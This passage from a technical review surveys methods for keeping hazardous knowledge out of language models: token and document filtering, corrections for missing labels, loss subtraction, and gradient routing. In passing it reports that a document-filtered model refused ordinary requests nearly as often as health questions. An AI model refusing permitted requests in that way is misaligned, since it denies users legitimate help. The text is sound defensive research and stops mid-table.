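It is hard to tell from what developers publish how well their filters work when a classifier misses harmful text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions the filter in one sentence, which says that it focused on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. In the 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said that it used safety classifiers to "help prevent" the use of harmful or sensitive content. The 2026 card for GPT-5.6 is slightly more cautious, saying that the classifiers "help prevent or reduce" it. The only example in either sentence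 is sexual material, including material that involves minors. In a summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data written for European regulators, OpenAI lists "safety filtering" alongside quality filtering and the removal of duplicates. Anthropic describes its data cleaning and filtering methods for Claude Fable 5 as "including deduplication and classification".

None of these statements gives a classifier's recall or the amount of text it removed. Casper and colleagues complain that such omissions make it hard to compare filters or explain why some work and others don't. Stella Biderman, who worked on the study by O'Brien and colleagues, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep pretraining details private because of competition and copyright risks.

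### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens to avoid discarding a whole document for a few harmful sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and wanted their models to remain good at biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

The medical experiments used two ways of filtering a token. *Loss masking* works like target thinning in the chess experiments, where the model still reads the token but does not learn to predict it. *Removal* also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model can't read it. Loss masking keeps sentences intact, which helps the model learn from the harmless words around the filtered token, but the model may still learn something about medicine from the text it reads and does not have to predict. Removal prevents this but leaves holes in the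 text.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering as a *compute slowdown*. They took a filtered model's loss on medical text and calculated how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the largest model, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model could match its loss on medical text with less than a 7,000th of the computation. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

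Part of this difference presumably comes from medical passages in documents that the document classifier classified as harmless. A lower threshold could have caught more of these passages, so the two figures alone don't show that filtering tokens is better. Rathi and Radford therefore trained models with 521 million parameters on data filtered at different thresholds, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently harmed the models' predictions of biology papers less than document filtering did.

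The effects were less dramatic on question-based tests than the figure of 7,000. On two sets of medical exam questions, both kinds of filtering reduced the largest model's score to close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced its score in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The two methods differed more clearly when the models wrote their own answers to common health questions. Token filtering reduced the correctness score to about a tenth of an unfiltered model's, while document filtering had a milder effect.

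Token removal also made medical knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until the models predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared the filtered models with one treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representation of harmful text. The token-removal model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masking model 3 times as many, and the document-filtering model 1.5 times as many.

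A model can learn to refuse medical questions even without medical knowledge. The model trained with token removal learned this better than the unfiltered model and refused about twice as many health questions. The model trained on filtered documents had trouble distinguishing health questions from ordinary requests, and refused ordinary requests nearly as often.

### Where the token labels come from

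People can label documents, but labeling millions of tokens by hand is hardly practical, so Rathi and Radford used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature responds to only a small part of what the model reads, and many correspond to a recognizable topic. They took an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, and had Claude describe each feature and decide whether it was medical. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained.

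A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four or more standard deviations above their average. The label then spread to neighboring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, until no more tokens qualified. This was meant to capture whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", and not just the technical word.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model on the entire corpus would have been too expensive, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a 224-million-parameter classifier on 8.2 million tokens. They had first trained its underlying language model for this task on a mix of medical papers and educational web pages. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a larger general-purpose model.

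That score measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels. If none of the 600 features responded to some kind of medical text, that text would be labeled harmless, and missing it wouldn't lower a classifier's score. The compute slowdown has a similar weakness, because Rathi and Radford used the same labeling method to choose which tokens of the medical test papers to count. The exam questions don't depend on these labels, so they are a useful check.

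### How much bad labels matter

To find out what happens with a worse classifier, Rathi and Radford took the decisions of their best one and reversed some of them at random. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. If r is the share of decisions reversed, the new error rate is

1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r = 0.11 + 0.78r

Reversing 10% of the classifier's decisions raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. The experiment measured the compute slowdown on medical text for models of up to 521 million parameters trained at each level of error.

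A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but had little effect when it was already high. This fits Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, where the last few percentage points of recall made the largest difference in well-trained models.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of missed harmful text, because the reversals went in both directions. Suppose 50,000 of 1,000,000 tokens are medical and 5% of a perfect classifier's decisions are reversed. The filter then keeps 2,500 medical tokens and removes 47,500 harmless ones. Label recall is still 95%, but precision falls to 50%.

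The loss of harmless text probably didn't weaken the filter, since deleting it would hardly make a model better at medicine. If anything, it would make the model worse at everything and hide some of the damage caused by the missed tokens. A developer still can't tell from these results how much weaker the filter would be at 95% or 90% recall. To measure that, the experimenters would have to let medical tokens through without deleting any additional harmless ones. Random reversals also spread the missed tokens evenly across medicine, so the results don't cover a classifier that misses an entire subtopic.

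### Making up for a weak classifier

Rathi and Radford argue that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if the developer sets a very low threshold and trains a large enough model. A low threshold removes nearly all of the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large model can learn enough from the harmless text that remains to keep most of its general ability.

Researchers tested aggressive filtering by using loss masking to filter out increasing shares of the training tokens in models of up to 521 million parameters. As models grew, aggressive filtering came closer to the goal of high loss on medical text and low loss on everything else. At any given size, though, filtering out more text also made the models worse at predicting non-medical text.

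All of these filters used the best classifier, so the experiment shows the effect of a low threshold but not whether a low threshold can make up for a poor classifier. That depends on how the poor classifier scores the harmful text it misses. If missed passages score just below the threshold, lowering it a little will catch them. If dangerous lecture transcripts score as low as cooking recipes, the developer would have to remove the recipes too in order to remove the transcripts.

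Discarding so much harmless text may also become a bigger drawback as developers run short of data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality web text, not dangerous text. They trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained for long enough on the unfiltered sample. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order. If models can learn from scrambled text, they may also learn from scraps of dangerous documents that get through a filter.

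### Learning from weak labels

A developer may have only rough labels for training a classifier. To test this case, Rathi and Radford labeled whole sentences or whole documents and gave every token the label of the text it came from. Token classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse than those trained on the autoencoder's labels. Models trained on the data they filtered still lost much of their ability in medicine, although the filters became less effective relative to those trained on the autoencoder's labels as models grew.

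In another test, small, weak classifiers labeled the training data for larger ones. The larger token classifier became more accurate than the weak one that had labeled its data, while the larger document classifier was consistently less accurate than its weak labeler. Token classifiers may do better because they have many more examples to learn from, so each labeling mistake matters less, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

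The result is encouraging for developers who can't label text very accurately. It is less relevant to developers whose labels leave out an entire part of the subject, because the weak classifiers were trained on a smaller sample of the same medical texts as the strong ones.

It is also unclear whether larger models need stricter filters. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Casper and colleagues also list as an open question whether larger models, which tend to learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters in Rathi and Radford's study and 6.9 billion in O'Brien and colleagues' study, far fewer than the models that developers worry about most.

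## Can a training objective correct for missing labels?

Developers who can't find the unlabeled harmful data can instead change the training loss so that missing labels do less damage. Researchers have mostly designed such losses for classifiers, including those that filter training data. The same algebra also gives a loss for training a generative model on data that still contains unlabeled harmful examples.

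### Missing labels as one-sided noise

Suppose a developer trains a classifier by treating every unlabeled document as harmless. If every labeled document really is harmful, the only labeling errors are harmful documents treated as harmless. Researchers call such errors *label noise*. With a label recall of c, a harmful document has the wrong label with probability 1 − c.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to correct a loss when the developer knows the error rates. On average over the labeling errors, the corrected loss equals the loss under the right labels. As before, ℓ(+) and ℓ(−) are the losses when the right answer is "harmful" and "harmless". With one-sided noise, their formula gives these losses:

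labeled harmful document: [ℓ(+) − (1 − c) · ℓ(−)] / c

unlabeled document: ℓ(−)

To check this, suppose a harmful document is labeled with probability c. The labeled case contributes ℓ(+) − (1 − c) · ℓ(−) to its average loss and the unlabeled case contributes (1 − c) · ℓ(−), so the total is ℓ(+). Averaging the loss over a whole corpus gives the positive-unlabeled risk for a leftover pool, so a neural network can overfit it in the same way.

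The table shows the two weights in the loss of a labeled document. The last column applies them to a document that the classifier considers 90% likely to be harmful. This column uses *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classifiers, which is −ln of the probability given to the right answer. With complete labels, this document's loss would be 0.11.

| Label recall c | Weight on ℓ(+) | Weight on ℓ(−) | Corrected loss |
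|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| 50% | 2 | −1 | −2.09 |
| 10% | 10 | −9 | −19.67 |

At 10% recall, the document has a loss of −19.67 if it is labeled and 2.30 if it isn't. The average is still 0.11, but it takes many documents to get close to it. The variance from labeling is (1 − c)/c times the squared difference between ℓ(+) and ℓ(−). Because (1 − c)/c rises from 0.11 at 90% recall to 9 at 10% recall, a developer would need 81 times as many harmful documents to estimate the loss equally well. The error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove also weakens, since one of its terms is proportional to (2 − c)/c, which is 1.2 at 90% recall and 19 at 10%.

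*High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) found that when examples have many features relative to the amount of data, a tuned correction gives more accurate results than an unbiased loss. Both methods require knowing the label error rates.

Natarajan and colleagues also offer a method without negative weights, which counts mistakes on labeled documents more heavily. With one-sided noise, a mistake on a labeled document gets a weight of 1 − c/2, and a mistake on an unlabeled one gets c/2. At 60% recall, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. This has the same effect as Elkan and Noto's correction, which lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3. According to *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on telescope data, the ranking also stays the same with errors in both directions, if the labels are correct on average and the errors depend only on the true class.

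In experiments on six small datasets, the setting closest to missing labels gave wrong labels to 30% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. The corrected loss was more accurate than the weighting method on four datasets and less accurate on two. Using the wrong error rates usually cost little accuracy. With one-sided noise, it is easy to see why. If true recall is c and the developer uses an estimate ĉ, the average loss of a harmful document becomes

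(c/ĉ) · ℓ(+) + (1 − c/ĉ) · ℓ(−)

As long as ĉ is less than twice c, the right answer has more weight than the wrong one.

The same formula shows why the method fails when labeling depends on the text. In the earlier example, labelers found 90% of the harmful documents with obvious keywords and 10% of those without, for an overall recall of 50%. Even if the developer knows the overall recall exactly and sets ĉ to 50%, c is only 10% for harmful documents without keywords. Their average loss is therefore 0.2 · ℓ(+) + 0.8 · ℓ(−), and the classifier learns to classify them as harmless. Natarajan and colleagues leave label noise that depends on the example to future work.

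### Correcting the loss or the predictions

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended this approach to neural networks with any number of classes. It describes labeling errors with a *noise matrix*, which lists the probability that an example of each true class gets each label. The matrix is simple when the only errors are missing labels.

| True class | Labeled harmful | Unlabeled |
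|---|---|---|
| Harmful | c | 1 − c |
| Harmless | 0 | 1 |

*Backward correction* multiplies the losses by the inverse of this matrix, which gives the corrected loss above. *Forward correction* changes the predictions instead. If the classifier gives a document a probability p of being harmful, the matrix turns this into a probability c · p of being labeled, and training compares that probability with the actual label. The loss is −ln(c · p) for a labeled document and −ln(1 − c · p) for an unlabeled one. With 60% recall (c = 0.6), the loss for an unlabeled document with p = 1 is only 0.92, while without the correction it would be infinite. Forward correction avoids negative weights, and with enough data, a sufficiently flexible network still has its lowest loss when it predicts the true probability that each document is harmful.

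In the most relevant test, Patrini and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in one class of film reviews and 5% in the other, roughly equivalent to 60% recall with a few false positives. A simple network trained on these labels was 58% accurate. Forward correction raised this to 81% and backward correction to 82%, compared with 87% for a network trained on the original labels. When they had to estimate the matrix of label error rates from the noisy labels, accuracy was 73% with forward correction and 77% with backward correction.

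A poor estimate of the matrix can remove the benefit. On photographs in 100 classes with 60% of the labels changed, forward correction reached 68% accuracy with the true matrix and 16% with the estimated one, about the same as with no correction. The estimate comes from examples that a first network confidently assigns to a class. Patrini and colleagues mostly used the example at the 97th percentile of the scores, because the highest score is unreliable. If only 1% of a corpus is harmful, the document at the 97th percentile is almost certainly harmless, and the estimate of recall would be close to zero. A developer would need a percentile well above 99.

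Memorization is a problem even with the right matrix. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) point out that a network able to memorize its training data can reach the lowest forward-corrected loss by reproducing the noisy labels. With missing labels, such a network predicts p = 1 for every labeled document and p = 0 for every unlabeled one, just as it would without the correction. The gains on film reviews show that networks don't always memorize the labels this completely in practice.

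Both corrections also assume that labeling errors depend only on the true class. Patrini and colleagues write that little is known about learning when errors depend on the input.

### Losses that need no error rates

Some losses tolerate wrong labels without an estimate of how many there are. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) studied *symmetric* losses, for which ℓ(+) and ℓ(−) always add up to a constant, C. One example is the *mean absolute error*, which is 2 − 2u, where u is the probability the classifier gives the label. It can't exceed 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single wrong label can have a large effect on training with cross-entropy.

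Suppose that a harmful document has a probability e of being labeled. With a symmetric loss, its average loss is

e · ℓ(+) + (1 − e) · [C − ℓ(+)] = (2e − 1) · ℓ(+) + (1 − e) · C

Training lowers ℓ(+), as it should, if e is above one half, but raises it if e is below one half. The outcome resembles a majority vote among similar documents, and the size of the majority doesn't matter much if the classes are easy to separate.

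This method can therefore handle labeling that depends on the text, within limits. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best classifier stays the same if every example has less than a 50% chance of a wrong label and the best classifier has zero loss on correct labels. The keyword example violates the first condition, since a harmful document without keywords has only a 10% chance of being labeled, and so a 90% chance of a wrong label. The second condition is also hard to meet, because it fails wherever harmful and harmless documents overlap. At 60% recall, harmful documents have a weight of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and harmless ones have a weight of 1, so the classifier leans towards "harmless" in those areas.

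Ghosh and colleagues tested film reviews with different rates of label errors in the two classes. Training with mean absolute error gave 84% accuracy, compared with 79% for cross-entropy. Both reached 88% with the original labels. But mean absolute error can make training very slow. Zhang and Sabuncu used it on correctly labeled photographs in 100 classes and reached 38% accuracy after 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached almost 40% after seven.

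They proposed a compromise called *generalized cross-entropy*:

(1 − u^q) / q

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is half the mean absolute error. On photographs in ten classes, with 40% of labels replaced at random, setting q to 0.7 raised accuracy from cross-entropy's 82% to 87%. When 40% of the images in certain classes were instead given the label of one similar class, the same setting lowered accuracy from 80% to 77%. Forward correction using the true matrix of label-error rates reached 88% in that case. Missing labels are more like the second kind of noise, because every error labels a harmful document as harmless.

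A truncated version, which ignores examples whose label has a probability of 50% or less, did better on the second kind, at 82%. In a developer's data, it would drop unlabeled documents that look harmful, which is useful, but also labeled documents that look harmless. In the keyword example, these are the 500 labeled documents without keywords, the only evidence about that group. A developer who trusts the labels should exempt labeled documents from truncation.

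Slow or incomplete learning remains a concern in recent work. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) makes any loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all possible labels. It also proposes two new losses with a setting that makes training easier. The guarantee for label errors that depend on the class still requires the best classifier to have zero loss.

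### Finding and changing the wrong labels

Another approach is to leave the loss alone and look for wrong labels. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) train a classifier on the noisy labels and use it to score examples it was not trained on. Each class's threshold is the average score for that class among the examples labeled with it. An example's likely true class is the one with the highest score among those whose thresholds it reaches. If that class differs from its label, the example counts as mislabeled. The developer then removes these examples and trains again, weighting the remaining examples to make up for the removals. In ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labeled "projectile".

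The method estimates the error rates itself but assumes they depend only on the true class. For missing labels, the threshold for "harmful" is the average score of held-out labeled documents, which is also Elkan and Noto's estimate of recall. If labels are missing at random and the classes are separable, a perfect classifier gives every harmful document the same score, c, so all the missed ones meet the threshold and the method finds them. In the keyword example the threshold is 0.82, so the method finds only the 500 missed documents with keywords, as Elkan and Noto's correction does. Northcutt and colleagues designed the thresholds to handle classes of very different sizes, which should help when harmful documents are rare, but they can't help with documents that hardly ever get labels.

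*A Novel Perspective for Positive-Unlabeled Learning via Noisy Labels* (Tanaka, Ikami and Aizawa, 2021) corrects the labels during training. It first gives every unlabeled example a fractional label equal to the class prior (the share of examples that are positive), then repeatedly replaces that label with the average of the network's recent predictions. On newsgroup posts, this gave an error rate of 13.1%, compared with 15.0% for the non-negative method of Kiryo and colleagues. Most of the gain came from the fractional labels, since the error was 15.9% when all unlabeled posts started as negatives. However, 56% of the posts were positive. If only 1% of a corpus is harmful, the starting label is 0.01, which is hardly different from labeling every unlabeled document harmless. If the network's early predictions miss harmful documents written in plain language, the new labels will contain the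 same mistake.

### Subtracting harmful data from a generative model's loss

A better classifier still has to filter the data before a developer can train a model on them. A developer could skip that step and correct the loss of the generative model itself. Suppose that a share β of the unlabeled data is harmful. By the same steps as for the positive-unlabeled risk, the average loss on clean data is

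L_clean = (L_unlabeled − β · L_harmful) / (1 − β)

The developer can estimate L_harmful from the labeled harmful set, if it is representative. Since 1 − β is a constant, minimizing this loss trains the model as usual on the unlabeled data while raising its loss on the labeled harmful data. Some unlearning methods also raise the loss on harmful data, but here the formula determines how strongly. If each unlabeled document gets a weight of 1, each labeled one gets −(1 − c)/c. This is −0.11 at 90% recall and −9 at 10%, the same as the weights on ℓ(−) in the first table. At low recall, a few labeled documents have to cancel the effect of many missed ones, so any peculiarities of those few are greatly amplified.

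The formula is safe with unlimited data, because the subtraction removes exactly the harmful part of the unlabeled data. In practice, a generative model can overfit the formula, as a classifier can. The labeled documents may not appear in the unlabeled data, so the model can lower the estimate of L_clean without limit by making those documents ever less probable. One remedy is the floor at zero that Kiryo and colleagues used for classifiers.

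That floor would probably be too low for a language model. Many sentences can continue in several ways, so even an excellent model has a loss well above zero on clean text. The estimate could therefore fall far below any plausible value before it reached the floor. A developer could set a higher floor using the loss on documents that reviewers have confirmed are harmless.

### A test on image generators

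In *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025) tested the subtraction on *diffusion models*, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Training adds noise to an image, and the loss measures the model's error in predicting that noise. They used the subtraction with a floor at zero and added a term that also raises the loss on labeled images. This term levels off as the loss grows, so raising the loss further barely improves the objective.

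The experiments used harmless stand-ins for sensitive images, such as odd digits for a model that should draw only even ones. The unlabeled data contained one unwanted image for every ten wanted ones. There were as many labeled unwanted images as unlabeled ones, so label recall was 50%. The first comparison model was trained normally on the unlabeled data. The second was also trained to raise the loss on labeled images, but with all the unlabeled ones treated as wanted. A classifier then counted the unwanted images each model generated.

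| Unwanted images | Ordinary training | Unlabeled treated as wanted | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd digits | 9.6% | 9.2% | 2.2% |
| Animals (CIFAR-10) | 23.8% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
| Vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 8.3% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Animals (STL-10) | 17.6% | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| Women's faces | 13.4% | 13.2% | 2.7% |

The model for faces had been pretrained, and the others started from scratch. In all ten experiments, subtraction reduced the share of unwanted images by 34% to 80% compared with ordinary training. Raising the loss on labeled images without correcting for the missed ones had almost no effect.

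The comparison had no baseline with perfect labels, so it is hard to tell how close this came to complete removal. Some of the remaining "unwanted" images may also be mistakes by the classifier, which was wrong about 4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1.5% on digits. Takahashi and colleagues describe the loss of image quality as extremely small, but the digits' score on the standard measure, where lower is better, worsened by 41% in one experiment and 69% in the other. The score for vehicle images after fine-tuning improved.

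The experiments used a β of 0.1, close to the true value of 0.091. On CIFAR-10, values of 0.15 to 0.2 removed more unwanted images, so the β that correctly estimates the clean loss isn't necessarily the best one for removal. A higher β trains the model against unwanted images more strongly than is needed to cancel the missed ones. The higher values also reduced quality for pictures of animals.

In a small test, researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, to generate middle-aged men but never one particular actor. The actor appeared in 16 of the 80 unlabeled images and in 20 labeled ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, 20% of the generated images showed the actor, compared with 1% after subtraction. But training diverged with the floor at zero, so the researchers had to switch to the absolute value that Hammoudeh and Lowd had proposed for classifiers. This suggests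 that the loss may be hard to control in larger models.

### What subtraction can't cancel

Subtraction works by canceling what labeled and missed examples have in common. Suppose recall is 60%, so each labeled document has a weight of −0.67 and each missed one has a weight of +1. If ten documents describe the same technique and six of them are labeled, the labeled ones contribute −4 and the four missed ones +4, so the model should learn nothing about the technique overall.

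Now suppose that only one document describes the technique. It has a 40% chance of being missed, in which case it has a weight of 1 and teaches the model as much as any other document would. It has a 60% chance of being labeled, in which case training pushes the model away from it with a weight of −0.67. The average weight is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.67 ≈ 0, so the loss is unbiased. But the developer trains with only one set of labels, and if this document is missed, there is no labeled document about the technique to offset what the model learns from it.

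If labels are missing at random and recall is c, the probability that all k documents about a technique are missed is (1 − c)^k. For three documents, that is 6% at 60% recall and 0.1% at 90%. The techniques most likely to have no labeled documents are therefore the ones with the fewest documents, which a model may not learn well anyway. Subtraction should be better suited to removing general competence, because a model learns that from hundreds of documents, both labeled and missed.

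Even shared content may not cancel completely. A large model can make the exact wording of the labeled documents less probable while still learning the technique from the missed ones. This is the generative version of a classifier memorizing its labeled examples. It is more likely when there are few labeled documents and training repeats them often.

Cancellation also fails if the labels miss a whole category, however many documents that category contains. Takahashi and colleagues describe a model that should not draw odd digits but has labeled examples of only 1, 3, 5 and 7. It would still draw 9s. They suggest adding some 9s to the labeled set, and they expect a few photographs to be enough to stop a model from generating a particular person's face. A developer whose labels cover scientific papers but no lecture transcripts could add a few harmful transcripts, but would first have to find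 them.

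## Can harmful knowledge be confined to removable parts of a model during training?

Developers can arrange training so that harmful knowledge collects in a small set of parameters, and then delete those parameters. When some of the harmful data was unlabeled, this method removed more of the unwanted knowledge from small models than filtering did, but the models also lost some general ability. In most of these experiments, researchers hid labels at random, which is probably the easiest case.

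### Expand, route and delete

The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). Gradient routing controls which parameters each training example can change. The model makes its prediction as usual, and the developer then blocks or scales parts of the gradient.

To remove knowledge, Cloud and colleagues added extra *neurons*, the simple units in a model's layers, to an untrained model. When the model trained on labeled harmful text, they reduced the learning rate of the original neurons in the same layers, so that the new neurons did most of the learning. After training, they deleted the new neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on retain data to repair the damage from the deletion.

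They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. One fifth of the stories mentioned trees, forests or woodland, and these stood in for harmful data. They labeled varying shares of these stories at random and treated the rest as harmless. Whenever labels were missing, routing raised the loss on woodland stories more than filtering did, even after the models were retrained on 64 woodland stories. With complete labels, filtering held up best against this retraining. Routing also made the models worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

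The method allows a negative learning rate for the original neurons, which pushes them away from harmful text, whereas filtering has no such effect. If the researchers used negative rates here, part of routing's advantage may have come from those rates rather than from where the model stored its knowledge.

Cloud and colleagues' second experiment, on a 700-million-parameter model, covered a topic closer to dangerous knowledge. They routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons at first raised the loss by 1.7 nats on virology texts and 1.9 on ordinary web pages. After repair training and 20 steps of retraining on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.18 nats above its original level on virology, compared with 0.03 on web pages. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the measurement lowered the virology figure only to 0.17, so the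 removal extended to words that nobody had labeled. However, the effect was small, and retraining on two texts is a weak test of whether the model can relearn what was removed.

### How missed data could end up in the removable parameters

Cloud and colleagues explain these results with a conjecture they call *absorption*. Training on labeled text builds features in the removable parameters that are useful for the whole subject. Those features also reduce the model's prediction error on unlabeled harmful text, so training is less likely to build the same features elsewhere in the model.

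A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a model's knowledge of a subject is the sum of two numbers, *a* in the removable parameters and *b* in the kept ones, and that training raises them until a + b = 1. Each labeled document raises only *a*, and each missed one raises both equally. If label recall is c, then *b* grows 1 − c times as fast as *a*, and training ends with

b = (1 − c) / (2 − c)

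At 90% recall, the kept parameters hold 9% of the harmful knowledge, and at 60% they hold 29%. A filtered model has no removable parameters, so with enough training on the missed documents it would learn all of that knowledge. Real networks don't divide knowledge this neatly, but both parts are still trained to reduce the same prediction error, so whatever the removable part has learned leaves less for the kept part to correct.

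In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token for "California" to a single number in a model's internal state. Yet the tokens most closely aligned with that number later included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

The removable parameters can absorb knowledge from unlabeled harmful text only if they are active when the model reads it. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, a design with one group of neurons for labeled harmful text and another for everything else. Only one group is active at a time, so the first group was inactive when the model read unlabeled woodland stories and couldn't absorb anything from them. Deleting that group removed the knowledge only when every woodland story was labeled.

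### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, *Selective Gradient Masking*, which treats three kinds of data differently.

| Data | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled harmful | All | Removable only |
| Labeled retain | Kept only | Kept only |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The second rule prepares the model for the deletion by training it to work without the removable parameters. It also requires some documents that the developer is confident are harmless. A harmful document included in this group by mistake could do more damage than one missed elsewhere, because the removable parameters are switched off for this group and can't absorb any of the harmful knowledge.

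The removable part of the model is small. Language models process text with *attention heads*, which carry information between words, and with neurons in layers called MLPs. Shilov and colleagues set aside one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of either 2,048 or 4,096 neurons.

The main technical change concerns which gradients to block. An MLP computes h = σ(W₁x) and then y = W₂h, where x is the input, h holds the neurons' activations, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W₁ and W₂ are matrices of parameters. Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient at the activations of the original neurons. This stops updates to those neurons' weights in W₁ but not in W₂, whose gradient depends on the error at y and on h. Harmful text can therefore still change parameters in the part of the network that is kept. Blocking the gradient at the activations also stops error signals from passing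 through those neurons to earlier layers, which distorts the updates there.

Selective Gradient Masking avoids both problems because it computes all the gradients before setting those of the kept parameters to zero. In the Wikipedia experiment described below, the older method used computation so inefficiently that its finished model was only about as good as a model trained on filtered data was one fifth of the way through training. When Shilov and colleagues left W₂ and the matching attention parameters unmasked, the model kept more general knowledge, but the trade-off between removal and retention was worse than with filtering.

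### Removing Spanish

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for harmful knowledge. They marked a quarter of the English text as retain data and left the rest unlabeled. To control how many labels were missing, they moved a growing share of the Spanish text, chosen at random, into the unlabeled data.

For every nonzero share of missed Spanish tested, masking left the model with a higher loss on Spanish than either filtering or the older routing method. With 1% missed, the masked model came close to the perfect-label baseline. Masking also made the model slightly worse at English, with a final English loss about equal to what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. But at any given loss on English, the masked model had a higher loss on Spanish than the filtered one.

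Filtering was harder in this test than it would be on a realistic corpus, because Spanish made up about 60% of the tokens. A filter that missed 1% of the Spanish text left about 7 million Spanish tokens and, by the earlier formula, a residual share of about 2.5%. If harmful text were rare, the same recall would leave a residual share of about 1%.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much the missed text taught the part of the model that remained. They trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and found how much Spanish an ordinary model needed to match the masked model's loss. They define *leakage* as

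leakage = (harmful tokens that ordinary training needs for the same loss) / (missed harmful tokens)

With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. Its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, since the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. A filter would have needed a recall of about 99.87% to match masking at 80% recall.

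Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when labeling missed up to 40% of the Spanish text, and it fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The larger models also trained on more text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of data. An eightfold range of very small models is a weak basis for predicting what happens at hundreds of billions of parameters.

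The low leakage figures may understate how much capability remains. Leakage is measured in tokens, and the first million tokens of a language probably teach a model far more than the hundredth million, so a leakage of 0.7% can mean that well over 0.7% of the capability remains. Deleting parameters can also make a model give certain words far too low a probability, which raises the loss even if much of the knowledge is still there. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results by adjusting the model's overall preference for each word, but not in the leakage measurements, so actual leakage may be higher.

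### Evidence for absorption

If absorption is real, unlabeled Spanish should mainly change the removable parameters even without masking. To test this, Shilov and colleagues ran new stories through a trained model without masking and measured the size of the gradient relative to that of the parameters. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the removable parameters than in the kept ones, while English stories did the opposite. The removable parameters also responded much more strongly to Spanish than to English.

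The kept parameters, however, responded almost as strongly to Spanish as to English. By this measure, they should have learned a good deal from unlabeled Spanish text, yet leakage was low. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The test also used a model trained with perfect labels, so it shows how a cleanly divided model responds to Spanish, but not whether a model becomes cleanly divided when labels are missing.

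In another set of runs, Shilov and colleagues varied both how much Spanish the labels missed and how much English they wrongly flagged. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering at most combinations with imperfect recall, and its advantage was largest when recall was between 40% and 80%. It usually left the models with worse English, but this gap shrank as the labels got worse. In every run, all the stories marked as retain data were English, so the experiment does not test labeling mistakes in that group.

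### Removing biology from Wikipedia

To test masking with more natural labeling errors, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, again as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An automatic topic classifier supplied the labels, but it left the biology in medicine articles unlabeled. The researchers compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

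The table gives the results as *compute penalties*. A penalty of 95% means that an ordinary model would need 95% less computation to reach the same loss.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General topics |
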